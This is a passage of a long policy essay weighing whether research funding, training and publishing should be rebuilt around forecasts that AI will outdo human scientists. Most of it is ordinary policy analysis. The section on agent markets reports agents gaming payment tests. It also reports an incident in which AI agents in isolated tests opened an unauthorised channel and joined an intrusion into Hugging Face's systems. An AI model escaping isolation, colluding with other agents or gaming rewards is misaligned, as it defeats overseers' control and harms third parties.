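# Should science be reorganised on forecasts that AI will surpass human researchers?

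## What is being decided, and why it is hard

AI systems now do part of the work of scientific research. Some forecasters expect them to do all of it better than people within anything from a few years to several decades. Research councils, universities and journals make commitments that last as long, so they have to decide how far to plan around an ability that no AI system has yet shown across science.

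Doctoral places are one example. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that contains Britain's seven research councils, supported 5,115 new doctoral students in 2024–25, about 17 per cent of the national total. UKRI says it spent £465.5 million on studentships that financial year, and it aims to keep the number of new places roughly the same, except in the arts and humanities. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) plans to cut the places it funds through university training partnerships from 425 to 300 a year by 2029–30, according to Times Higher Education's *Will funding cuts devalue arts and humanities PhDs in the UK?* Meanwhile, UKRI is putting more than £40 million into over 320 new places in bioscience, AI and related fields.

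These commitments reach well into the next decade. AHRC has awarded each of 50 institutions three studentships a year for five years, starting in October 2026, so the last of those students will start in 2030. The British Library (2026) announced in September that AHRC would fund 14 doctoral projects starting between 2027 and 2030. Students on that scheme get four years of funding, according to the British Library's *Collaborative Doctoral Landscape Awards*, so the last of them will finish in about 2034. An official who settles the next round of places in December 2026 is choosing people who will look for research jobs in the 2030s.

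The official has to treat those places as a way of training researchers as well as buying research. As the OECD's *AI and scientific productivity* points out, researchers learn where research is done, much as apprentices do, by working alongside people who already know how. Some academics already use AI systems as "proxy graduate students" for brainstorming and for surveying a new topic. One of them warns, in Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?*, that the habit may put a field's training pipeline at risk. Getting the research done more cheaply would not by itself train anyone to supervise it in 2040.

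### What restructuring would change

The scientific ecosystem is the set of institutions that train, pay, publish, judge and credit researchers. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) helpfully describes these institutions as held together by a shared function, rationing the attention of qualified people. Peer review sends a new claim to a few specialists before everyone else spends time on it. Grant panels use a small number of expert hours to divide a limited sum of money. Authorship ties credit and responsibility to a named person. Readers take publication as a rough sign that a result is true, because verification (checking a result by replication, review or machine-checked proof) takes too much work to do every time. This account describes how the institutions work now. Refereeing in particular arose late and unevenly, and partly for reasons of public standing.

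Restructuring means changing what these institutions fund, whom they train or how they judge work. Adding a tool or a rule to the existing arrangement is a smaller step, though people often call both "adapting to AI". The restructuring examples below come from *Science*, a White House report to the US President (Kratsios, 2026).

| Part | Adding a tool or a rule | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A course on AI for doctoral students | Apprenticeships in the skilled trades that build instruments and prototypes, as another way into science |
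| Funding | Letting applicants charge AI services to a grant | A bounty for whoever first validates a drug target for a rare disease |
| Publication | A rule that authors disclose their use of AI | Papers that update automatically as the underlying data change |
| Evaluation | An AI assistant for peer reviewers | Software agents that rerun the analysis in a submitted paper and compare the output with its claims |
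| Credit | Naming the AI tool in the acknowledgements | A time-stamped record that credits each dataset, analysis and hypothesis to whoever produced it |

### The postwar system

The arrangement being questioned is largely American and dates from the end of the Second World War. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, how the country could carry its wartime science into peacetime. Bush's office had spent more than $536 million through some 2,500 contracts, according to *A New Endless Frontier* by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group (SCSP, 2026). The office signed contracts with universities and companies rather than building government laboratories, paid their overheads and let the scientists run their own work.

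Bush's answer, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, came out on 19 July 1945. The National Academies call it the most influential science policy report in US history. The report, reissued by the National Science Foundation (NSF, 2023), proposed a new agency with funds stable enough for long programmes. The agency would support research in universities and institutes and leave them in control of their staff and methods. Its budget would rise from $33.5 million in the first year to $122.5 million in the fifth. Politicians then argued over who should control the agency. Harry Truman vetoed the first bill in 1947, and Congress created the NSF only in 1950. Carnegie Science summarises the model as public funding, independent execution and merit-based review, and calls it the template for US science policy for the rest of the century.

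Even without AI, the model would be under some strain. By Kratsios's figures, American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times what government and higher education spend together. SCSP argues that Bush's division of labour, in which government funds research, universities make discoveries and industry applies them, no longer exists, partly because industry now has the most advanced tools.

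The forecasts about AI bear on a different part of Bush's reasoning. He called the number of trained scientists the "real ceiling" on new knowledge. Since a doctorate took at least six years from college entry, he expected the war to leave the country about 17,000 advanced degrees short in 1955. If AI surpasses human researchers, the number of trained scientists will no longer be the ceiling, and much of the case for paying to train them will need other grounds. Bush also had a record of success that today's planners lack. His office's methods had already worked for radar and penicillin, and he was asking the government to make those methods permanent.

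### Three claims about AI in research

People who disagree about reorganising science often have different AI abilities in mind. Hardly anyone disputes the weakest claim, that AI helps researchers. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) describes near-exponential growth in the use of AI models across nearly all domains of science for well over a decade.

A stronger claim, also true, is that AI beats humans at some research tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken researchers an enormous amount of laboratory time. AI systems also now prove new theorems.

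AI surpassing humans at research would justify the most drastic changes. Here, "surpassing" means doing all the research in a field, from choosing the question to judging the result, better than the best human teams. A funder who accepts only that AI helps researchers will buy computing time and teach people to use AI. One who accepts that AI beats humans at a particular task may stop paying people to do that task. Only the claim that AI surpasses humans at research as a whole puts in doubt whether a field should keep training close to as many human researchers as it does now. Examples of AI helping researchers or beating them at particular tasks, however many, don't establish that claim.

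The term "AI scientist" can blur the difference between doing research autonomously and doing it well. It refers to a system of AI agents meant to carry out a research project from hypothesis to written result, and a system can do that badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems from 0 to 5 by how little human intervention they need. At level 1, a system performs one bounded task. At level 3, it selects and runs experiments within a question that people have set. At level 5, it finds important problems and pursues them with no human intervention in the discovery process. The scale measures autonomy, not merit, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. A funder can therefore learn little about the quality of a project from a demonstration that a system ran it unaided.

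There is a further gap between closed-ended scientific questions, where someone already knows the answer, and open-ended research, where nobody does. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) identifies this gap, more than the models' capability, as what now holds autonomous science back. The gap also makes verification central to this debate, because open-ended results can't be checked against a known answer.

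It is also unclear whether choosing research questions is a skill at which anyone can be surpassed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) concedes that AI can do much of what scientists currently do, but leaves people to decide which possibilities matter. If that decision depends on human values as well as on judgement about what will work, AI could outdo people at everything else and still not settle what to study.

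### Three kinds of forecast

A speculative forecast is a prediction of an ability not yet observed. It can rest on extrapolation, expert judgement or argument. These fail in different ways, so it helps to know which one a planner is relying on.

The most important trend here is the growth in AI models' time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it takes *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months to grow from *h* to *H*. For example, a 20-hour horizon must double three times to reach 160 hours, roughly a working month. That takes one year if it doubles every four months and two years if it doubles every eight. This calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the measured tasks resemble research. Even with a one-month horizon, a model would still fail half of the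 month-long tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2047, machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate for the full automation of labour differed by more than 69 years. The two questions are somewhat different, but probably not different enough to justify a gap that large, and neither is specifically about research. The heads of AI companies are also experts, but they have a product to sell. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. MIT FutureTech is "cautiously ambivalent" about claims of that size.

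An argument from what AI could become depends on a chain of premises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) acknowledges that expert-level benchmark scores are a long way from expert-level usefulness, and that closing the gap will take a lot more work. But because the incentives to close it are huge, the paper judges it "fairly likely" that AI will match the best human researchers within the coming years. After that, the argument goes, total AI research capability would keep growing by many orders of magnitude, from a starting point equivalent to perhaps a hundred thousand expert researchers. This kind of reasoning can predict a sudden change that no trend line would show, but it is only as good as its weakest premise, and there may be no data to test that premise until the change happens.

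### Two ways to be wrong

An institution can reorganise itself for an AI ability that never arrives. Suppose a council halves its doctoral places in 2027 and reverses the decision in 2031. The first students admitted after the reversal would finish in about 2035, and there would be fewer people left to teach them. The OECD essay describes a slower loss, in which automation turns a technique into a black box and students may never learn it well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

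The opposite error is to be unprepared if the forecast ability does arrive. The council would then keep training thousands of people for work that has changed, while journals and grant panels designed for human output delay results that could have been useful years earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "extreme planning challenges" for institutions, because if each advance in AI research speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years.

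People who agree on the forecast can still disagree about whether to reorganise science, because they may differ on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that AI will surpass human researchers, *R* the harm from reorganising for nothing and *U* the harm from being unprepared. If there were only one chance to decide, reorganising would be the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *U*). Someone who thinks being unprepared is three times as bad as reorganising for nothing should therefore reorganise at any probability above 25 per cent, while someone who thinks the reverse should hold off unless it is above 75 per cent.

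In practice there is more than one chance to decide, so timing matters. Lead time, the time an institution needs between deciding on a change and having it work, can be very long in science. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* puts the American doctorate at six years and tenure at another six to eight, so a university that changes whom it admits will wait 12 to 14 years to see the effect among its permanent staff. A journal can change its disclosure rules much faster.

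Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign of a new AI ability and its full effect on a field. An institution can wait for that sign if the warning time is longer than the lead time. Otherwise, waiting makes it late. For example, if a change takes five years and the warning time is three, an institution that waits will finish two years late. Lead times are at least roughly known, but warning times are not, and people may not even agree on which sign was the reliable one.

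Waiting can still benefit an institution by keeping a choice open until more is known. This benefit, called option value, is greatest when the choice would be hard to reverse. A reversible measure, which can be undone easily if the forecast proves wrong, gives up little of it. For example, a funder can stop posting bounties next year, but it can't quickly reassemble a department it has closed.

There are three main positions. Kratsios wants to start building institutions for AI-enabled science now, before AI has the abilities he expects. Belic and Maheshwari (2026), in *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong*, object to remaking universities around an untested prospect. If research institutions applied the same caution, they would plan for the AI that exists. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, look for reforms that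 would be sound whether or not AI outperforms human researchers.

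## The case for rebuilding institutions before the ability arrives

People who want to rebuild scientific institutions now don't have to show that AI already surpasses human researchers. They have to show that an institution which waits for proof will start too late. Their case has four premises:

1. AI's ability to do research will grow quickly, within the period that today's decisions cover.
2. Institutions that ration scarce human thought will then become the bottleneck in science.
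3. Those institutions change more slowly than AI improves.
4. Being late would do more harm than rebuilding for an ability that never arrives.

If all four are true, the rebuilding should start before anyone has proved the ability.

The claims that AI will improve quickly and that there will be bottlenecks are both forecasts, though the second has partly come true. Kratsios cites a one-year rise of about 60 per cent in submissions to a leading AI conference, whose reviewers now have to deal with nonsensical AI-generated papers. Historical evidence can help establish how slowly institutions change. The last premise is a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and it is easy to overlook. Even someone who accepts all four premises could build the wrong institutions, because the argument gives a reason to start early but doesn't identify which new institutions would work.

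If AI sped up research, slow funding would become a bottleneck. Some American research grants take up to 20 months to arrive, according to Kratsios. Suppose a project waits that long for its money and then needs 24 months of research. If AI cut the research to three months, the whole project would take 23 months instead of 44. The research would go eight times as fast, but the project would go less than twice as fast, because 20 of the 23 months would be spent waiting for the grant.

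### The White House plan

The main government example comes from the United States, where Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published *Science: A New Golden Age* on 21 July 2026. A memo published with it, signed by Kratsios and Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out what agencies should favour in their budget requests for the 2028 fiscal year. It also gave agencies with research budgets of $3 billion or more 90 days, until 19 October, to submit plans to change how they fund science.

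Kratsios expects machine thinking to become abundant. The pace of science would then depend on how fast experiments return data, people make physical things and institutions make decisions. A government can't make cells divide faster, but it can change how it awards grants. Kratsios also warns that AI could make matters worse if institutions don't change, and compares the danger to a century of American firefighting. Putting out each small forest fire looked like a success, but dead wood built up until much larger fires broke out. Similarly, AI could help each researcher write more papers and applications while the people who check them fall further behind.

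His remedy is to start moving to "AI-native" institutions, whose rules, infrastructure, finances and culture would be built around powerful AI. But Kratsios doesn't predict that AI will surpass human researchers. He imagines trillions of AI agents running experiments and testing conjectures while people set the directions, pose the questions and make the judgements that require wisdom. Under this more cautious forecast, funders have reason to decide faster and build better ways of checking results, but not to train fewer scientists. The memo includes a request for agencies to expand fellowships.

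The plan's flagship is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy (DOE) to connect its supercomputers, AI systems, scientific instruments and datasets into a single platform. DOE's 17 national laboratories employ roughly 40,000 people and receive about $20 billion a year. The mission's aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

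Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7.2 per cent a year. Kratsios cites a study which found that research productivity in computer chips had fallen by about 7 per cent a year since the early 1970s, because each doubling of the transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Genesis would have to make all of American science improve about as fast as the productivity of chip research fell.

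How the government measures success also matters. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets the aim of doubling research "output", which is not the same as productivity or impact. AI could double the output of papers fairly soon, and Kratsios himself argues that more papers would not mean more discovery. Unless the government chooses a measure in advance, nobody will be able to prove in 2035 whether Genesis succeeded.

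### Older complaints and newer forecasts

Much of the plan would make sense even without AI, because it addresses problems that scientists complained about long before today's AI systems existed. Kratsios complains that researchers spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork, and that the government added at least 270 requirements to research grants between 1991 and January 2025. He also argues that review panels look for consensus and so turn down the most original proposals. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, the average age of scientists leading their first project rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2008.

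The table separates the main proposals by how much they depend on forecasts of AI.

| Proposal | Reason for it | Does it need the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships that researchers can take to any institution | Too much money goes to established institutions rather than to people | No |
| Grants of five years or more, with all the money set aside at the start | Short grants push researchers towards safe projects | No |
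| "Fast grants", with a few pages of application and a decision within a month | Applicants often wait most of a year | No |
| "Golden tickets", with which one reviewer can back a proposal that the panel might reject | Panels favour incremental work | No |
| X-Labs, independent teams of full-time scientists and engineers | Some problems are too big for a professor's group and too unprofitable for a company | No |
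| Software that continually rechecks published results | Many results fail to replicate, and AI is adding more papers | Partly |
| Robotic laboratories that choose and run their own experiments | AI will produce more ideas than people can test by hand | Partly |
| AI-native institutions and markets of research agents | Agents will do much of the research themselves | Yes |

The forecast still affects how useful the reforms marked "No" would be. In the earlier example, a fast grant that arrived in one month rather than 20 would shorten the project from 44 months to 25 without AI, making it 1.8 times as fast. If AI had already cut the research to three months, the same grant would shorten the project from 23 months to four, making it almost six times as fast. Fast grants are a reasonable idea now, and they would be much more useful if the forecast came true.

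A plan that combines both kinds of proposal is hard to judge as a whole. The success of fast grants would not be evidence that the AI forecasts are right, and fast grants could still be worthwhile if Genesis missed its target.

The foreign reforms that Kratsios mentions also address older complaints. Britain created a metascience unit, which collects data on research funding and tests new ways of awarding it, as part of an effort to make its funding system more efficient. Norway reorganised its research council around portfolios that follow the government's long-term research plan. Neither reform depends on what AI will be able to do. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* notes that the European Commission and some national governments are also developing strategies specifically for AI in science. But a government whose researchers already use AI has reason enough to write such a strategy,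 so these strategies don't show that officials share the American forecast.

### A market of research agents

The most speculative part of Kratsios's plan is an economy in which AI agents buy and sell research. For example, a funder might offer a million-dollar bounty for a drug target. An agent that notices a promising lead could then offer a smaller bounty to whoever can replicate it. Other agents would bid for the job, and the winner would hire a robotic laboratory over the internet to run the experiment and return signed results. Human experts would step in when the results were ambiguous, and software would release the payments as the work passed each milestone. Kratsios admits that "none of this exists today in a mature form".

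In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a market could help decide which hypotheses to test. As the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the limit becomes the money and equipment needed to test it. Peer review and tenure, which allocate grants and jobs among human scientists, may be too slow and informal for large numbers of agents working at machine speed. Prices could do some of this allocation. For example, a $50,000 experiment with a 1 per cent chance of success is worth running only if success would be worth more than $5 million.

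The $5 million in this calculation is hard to estimate, because scientists often can't tell how much a discovery will matter until years later. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that some of a discovery's value can't be reduced to money. They therefore want people to design the market so that it pays for research that benefits the public, as well as research that someone can sell.

Unlike Kratsios, who worries most about slow committees, they expect the backlog to move to the laboratory, because experiments will stay expensive unless someone invests heavily in the means to run them. If they are right, reforming grants and journals without building laboratories would mostly lengthen the queue of agents' experiments waiting to be run.

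A market would also reward agents for passing whatever test releases the payment. Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding ways to collect a reward without achieving its purpose. They are writing about simulated experiments, but the point applies just as well to bounties. Before opening such a market, a funder would need a reliable way to check results, and Kratsios lists large-scale verification among the things still to be built.

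*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives a more general account of why human institutions may not suit agents. Writing a paper used to take a lot of effort, which limited submissions. Researchers have reputations to protect, and reviewers judge partly independently. An agent can write papers quickly, and its operator can replace it with a copy that has no history. Several agents may also run on the same model and make the same mistakes, so ten favourable reviews could be worth no more than one. One of Törnberg's remedies is a journal at which operators earn credits by reviewing other work and use them to submit their own.

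Törnberg proposes testing his remedies rather than assuming they will work, by giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the science they produce. He describes MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, as a place to try this. This is the least risky way to build early, because nobody has to close a department or cancel a grant to run the experiment.

He also describes an incident that should worry anyone planning a market of agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them then joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information about the tests. The agents cooperated very well on something they should not have been doing, so a scientific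 market would need rules that still work when participants look for ways around them.

### Two scientific arguments for early redesign

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, published in June 2026, Raul Jimenez and nine colleagues concede that AI scientists are "not yet there". They say today's models, used alone, can generate hypotheses but can't reliably refute them. They also say these models don't reason, which is hard to reconcile with AI systems now proving new theorems. But they expect teams of agents that criticise and test one another's work to overcome such limits.

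Their main example is Denario, a system that some of them helped to build. In one demonstration, they asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity mathematically well-behaved, and it did so on its own. The result is impressive, but people chose the problem, so it is better evidence that AI can solve hard problems than that it can run a research programme.

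Jimenez and his colleagues want to redesign institutions so that AI can be useful, as well as to speed up science. They argue that good rules often make a technology usable on a large scale, as traffic codes and driving licences did for cars. The comparison supports developing rules alongside a technology more strongly than developing them in advance, since governments introduced driving licences after cars were already on the road.

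They list six problems for institutions to solve:

- people using AI to cause harm, for instance with dangerous biology
- agents running physical experiments without proper authorisation
- floods of plausible but unreliable papers
- researchers converging on the same methods because they consult the same models
- people losing the expertise that deeper discoveries need
- AI systems improving themselves in unsafe ways

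Most of these problems could arise with today's AI. For example, made-up citations have already led a large preprint server to publicise penalties for authors. Unsafe self-improvement depends most on a forecast. The case made by Jimenez and his colleagues would therefore largely hold even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. That makes it more secure than Kratsios's case for AI-native institutions, but it also means that most of it isn't really a case for acting on forecasts.

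Ross King relies on forecasts much more heavily. He helped to create Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes and that he describes as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, published in August 2026, he discusses the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems by 2050 that can automate discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. King says progress is ahead of schedule. He argues that machines can already perform the individual parts of science, and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. But he thinks people are still better at identifying which questions are important rather than merely tractable.

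When a university should start to change depends heavily on when the ability arrives. Suppose changing its permanent staff takes 14 years, the upper end of the American estimate for training and tenure. If the ability arrives in 2050, the university can wait until 2036 to begin and will have ten more years of evidence, but if it arrives in 2035, the university should have begun in 2021. Someone who thinks 2050 is about right has little reason to hurry, so the case for starting now depends on how far ahead of schedule progress is.

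### The money so far

On 22 July, the day after Kratsios published his report, the White House announced that more than 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. That is a small share of the roughly $200 billion the government spends on research and development each year, especially since some of the commitments cover several years.

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives a partial breakdown in AIP's *White House science vision puts individuals before institutions* (2026):

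| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Over $250 million for the first research awards |
| Department of Defense | Over $200 million from the 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from the 2027 budget |
| NASA | An estimated $100 million or more over the next few years |
| Companies and other members of the Genesis consortium | Over $800 million, which may include goods and services |

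The federal sums in the table come to about $1.85 billion, well under half the headline figure. The first awards went to 278 projects. The largest award provides $60 million over three years for using AI in nuclear energy, about a fifth of the money announced for all 278.

Other agencies have started work too. The Department of Agriculture plans a competition for AI tools in farming, according to Science Societies. The National Science Foundation is trying out golden tickets in one directorate and has launched X-Labs. So far the agencies are mostly awarding AI-themed research grants or testing reforms that don't depend on the forecast, and they are a long way from an economy of research agents.

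But Kratsios told a congressional committee on 22 July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 and that the Genesis money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut the National Science Foundation by 53 per cent and NASA's science programmes by 42 per cent, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. It would also cut the US Geological Survey by 37 per cent and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration by 28 per cent.

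The case for rebuilding early gives no reason for these cuts. If ideas become easy to produce and testing them becomes the bottleneck, a government should want more laboratories, instruments and people who can check results. The memo includes a request that agencies spend a larger share of their budgets on foundational research, but that research could still get less money if the budgets become much smaller.

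The cuts also make the bet harder to reverse. A government that pays for Genesis with new money can cancel it and still have its other programmes. Donovan (2026), in *OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations*, says that DOE is instead taking the money from existing projects, and that scientists have told him they must now justify every project in terms of Genesis. He also cites figures from the Association of American Universities showing that doctoral applications from American students rose by 3 per cent from 2025 to 2026, but admissions fell by 13 per cent for American students and 17 per cent for foreign ones. The United States is already training fewer researchers, whether or not AI will be able to replace them, though the figures don't show that Genesis is the cause.

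### Who stands to gain

Donovan, who used to work in the office that Kratsios now runs, thinks the forecasts are largely a pretext. He argues that the plan is meant to move money from universities to the administration's supporters, particularly the large AI companies. On this view, the companies benefit twice, because expectations about their products justify the plan and the plan gives public researchers a reason to use those products.

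There is some evidence that AI companies stand to gain from rebuilding early. DOE has signed agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI companies. Google is contributing $40 million to Genesis in AI tokens and cloud credits, which researchers will presumably spend on Google's services. Some of the scholarly arguments also come from interested parties. The proposal for a market of research agents has seven authors, all at Google DeepMind, which develops such agents.

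Kratsios answers that AI research already has plenty of private capital and that the government should instead direct AI towards problems whose solution would open up whole fields. In his memo, he tells agencies to favour work that industry is unlikely to do by itself, such as building shared datasets. Universities also still have a place, with 142 of them in the first Genesis projects alongside 157 companies, according to AIP. But a breakdown of how much money each participant receives, and how much of it goes on commercial AI services, would test Donovan's charge much better than a count of participants.

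A forecast that helps a company sell AI can still be correct, and the company may know more than anyone else about what its next model can do. Its financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence before spending public money, but not a reason to assume the forecast is wrong. Critics can have interests too, since universities stand to lose grants and influence if the money goes elsewhere.

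Other critics care more about who will control the money. OMB has proposed a rule that would give political appointees the final say over research grants. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos that the administration's actions, taken together, weaken scientific independence and give political appointees more power. Neal Lane, a former director of the National Science Foundation, expects officials to use Kratsios's report to justify further cuts. According to Kovac, when members of Congress raised the rule with Kratsios, he replied that too few grants now aim at groundbreaking ideas and that awards would still depend on merit. His reply may explain why he wants different grants, but it doesn't explain why political appointees would choose them better than scientists, so someone could accept every forecast in his report and still oppose the rule.

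The government has since made its own expectations harder to interpret. On 29 September Trump signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. If an agency now asks Congress for money to speed up drug discovery with "super intelligence", the term could mean software already on sale or an ability that nobody has yet seen.

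## The case for planning around the AI that exists

Some people want research institutions to plan only for abilities that AI has already demonstrated, even if they expect AI to keep improving. They argue that money and attention are limited, that existing methods could meet known needs in science, and that planning for a conjecture takes resources from those needs whether or not the conjecture comes true. A university that followed this rule would still buy AI tools and teach students to use them, but it wouldn't cut doctoral places because of what a model might be able to do in 2032.

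Officials would find the rule fairly easy to apply, since they can ask to see an ability demonstrated but can't check a forecast for 2035 until that year. But a plan made today may take effect in ten years. AI's inability to do something today is a good reason to leave it out of a ten-year plan only if that inability will last for most of the period.

### Work that needs doing now

Researchers once spent 329.5 hours over six months trying to put nine data files from the Cancer Imaging Archive, a collection of medical scans, into a common form. They found only 41 fields that matched across three or more of the files. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, use this example to show what holds back AI in science. They think the main obstacles are social, and that stories about future "AI scientists" distract people from removing them. They list four obstacles:

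- Universities reward people for building AI models, which newer models soon replace, more than for building datasets, which can stay useful for decades.
- Funders pay for hundreds of narrow applications rather than for problems that many fields share, such as simulating fluids quickly.
- Laboratories keep their data in incompatible formats.
- Few researchers have enough computing power. Only 10 per cent of the scientists in one survey had state-of-the-art hardware, and only 5 per cent of AI researchers in Africa have what they need for complex tasks.

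Channing and Ghosh also object to the "AI scientist" story. They see little evidence that human-level AI is close, and they worry that waiting for it will delay advances that current methods could produce. They think people who tell this story undervalue human expertise and forget that science should help people understand the world as well as solve problems.

AlphaFold is the best example for those who favour planning around the AI that exists. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, started with seven structures in 1971 and now holds more than 230,000. A recurring competition called CASP gave researchers a common prediction problem and a way to score their answers. AlphaFold depended on both. If biologists had put off this work until AI was good enough to use the results, AI would have had much less to learn from.

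This is a strong argument for funding data, but it doesn't show that forecasts hinder that funding. Channing and Ghosh don't name a funder that postponed a dataset because it expected AI to make the dataset unnecessary. Kratsios, whose plan depends much more on forecasts, tells agencies to favour shared datasets. Channing and Ghosh also say that attempts to build AI scientists have had results "ranging from disappointing to actively harmful", but the case study they cite concerns IBM's Watson for Oncology, an older product that recommended cancer treatments. Channing and Ghosh both work at Hugging Face, which hosts shared models and datasets, so they have an interest in this debate too.

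A funder who wants to ignore forecasts might still need one to decide which data work to pay for. If AI will soon match up nine files in an afternoon, the funder shouldn't pay people to do it by hand for months. But no future model can recover a sample's temperature if nobody wrote it down, so recording data properly is more urgent than tidying up existing data.

### How "if" becomes "then"

The worry that imagined futures will distract from present problems is older than today's AI. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethicists for debating immortality and mind-reading machines, which they thought nanotechnology might one day make possible. He noticed that their arguments tended to begin with "if this becomes possible" and end by demanding action now, as if the possibility were already established.

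For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. Nordmann accepts that this is reasonable. But it can easily turn into the claim that anyone who questions anti-ageing research today is complicit in killing, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

If AI surpasses human researchers, universities may need to train fewer of them. Whether universities should cut doctoral places now also depends on how likely AI is to reach that level, when it would do so and how long universities would take to respond.

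A trend line can make it especially easy to forget that a forecast is conditional. Nordmann describes a workshop on devices that let completely paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices could handle 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or roughly five letters, per minute about four years later. According to the workshop's draft minutes, communication might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that faster spelling wasn't a step towards transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. A similar objection applies to extrapolating AI's time horizon, because doing longer software tasks might not lead to doing research.

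Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. Similarly, Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that unrealistic scenarios in applied ethics can do harm by diverting attention from more urgent issues. This part of the argument applies even better to science funding, because money a research council spends on one project is unavailable for others, while an ethicist can think about two problems in the same week.

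Another philosopher replied in the same journal in 2008 that the real issue was how much good or harm is at stake, not speculation, so it can make sense to prepare for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. By the earlier formula, someone who thinks that being unprepared would be nine times as bad as reorganising for nothing should reorganise at any probability above 10 per cent. The philosopher also warned that banning speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

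It is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a possibility just because it is improbable. But the harm from being unprepared for an AI that has never existed is as hard to estimate as the chance that it will arrive. The reply is also a better argument for thinking about the future than for rebuilding institutions around it, because thinking takes far fewer resources.

Other philosophers have considered when speculation is useful. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend it partly as groundwork for later practical decisions, as long as researchers are clear about its purpose and don't treat the technology as inevitable. Grunwald gives speculation a place in thinking about new technologies, but doesn't count it as applied ethics. A funder could draw a similar line by paying for studies of what it would do if AI surpassed human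 researchers, without basing next year's budget on them.

Nordmann's argument is less useful on timing. He says one sensible strategy for ethicists is to wait until a technology raises a real problem and then write about it. A university that needs 12 to 14 years to change its permanent staff can't respond that quickly.

Nordmann recommends looking at the visions of the future behind research that someone is already funding. The Genesis Mission's forecasts clearly qualify, so even Nordmann would have planners examine them closely and ask what problems they would solve.

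One of Nordmann's judgements about what was credible also looks worse now. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for saying that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. That possibility is much easier to take seriously now than it was in 2007, and a planner who had followed Nordmann would have started thinking about it late.

### What today's agents lack

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed technical case against planning for AI scientists. Bisht and colleagues accept that AI is already useful as a "co-scientist" while people do part of the work, such as choosing the problem or interpreting the results. They also make an exception for mathematics, where software can find a mistake in a formal proof within seconds.

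The argument is about the natural sciences, where finding a mistake can take months. Its example is the search for solid battery electrolytes, materials that would carry lithium ions through a battery without a liquid. A computer can estimate in hours whether a candidate material is stable, but making the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the measurements.

Bisht and colleagues first argue that AI agents don't choose their own problems well. AI works best on things people can measure, so researchers are tempted to treat whatever they can't measure as unimportant. MatterGen, an AI system, can propose new materials with almost any property a user specifies, but a battery scientist still has to decide whether the bottleneck is conductivity, stability or manufacturing cost.

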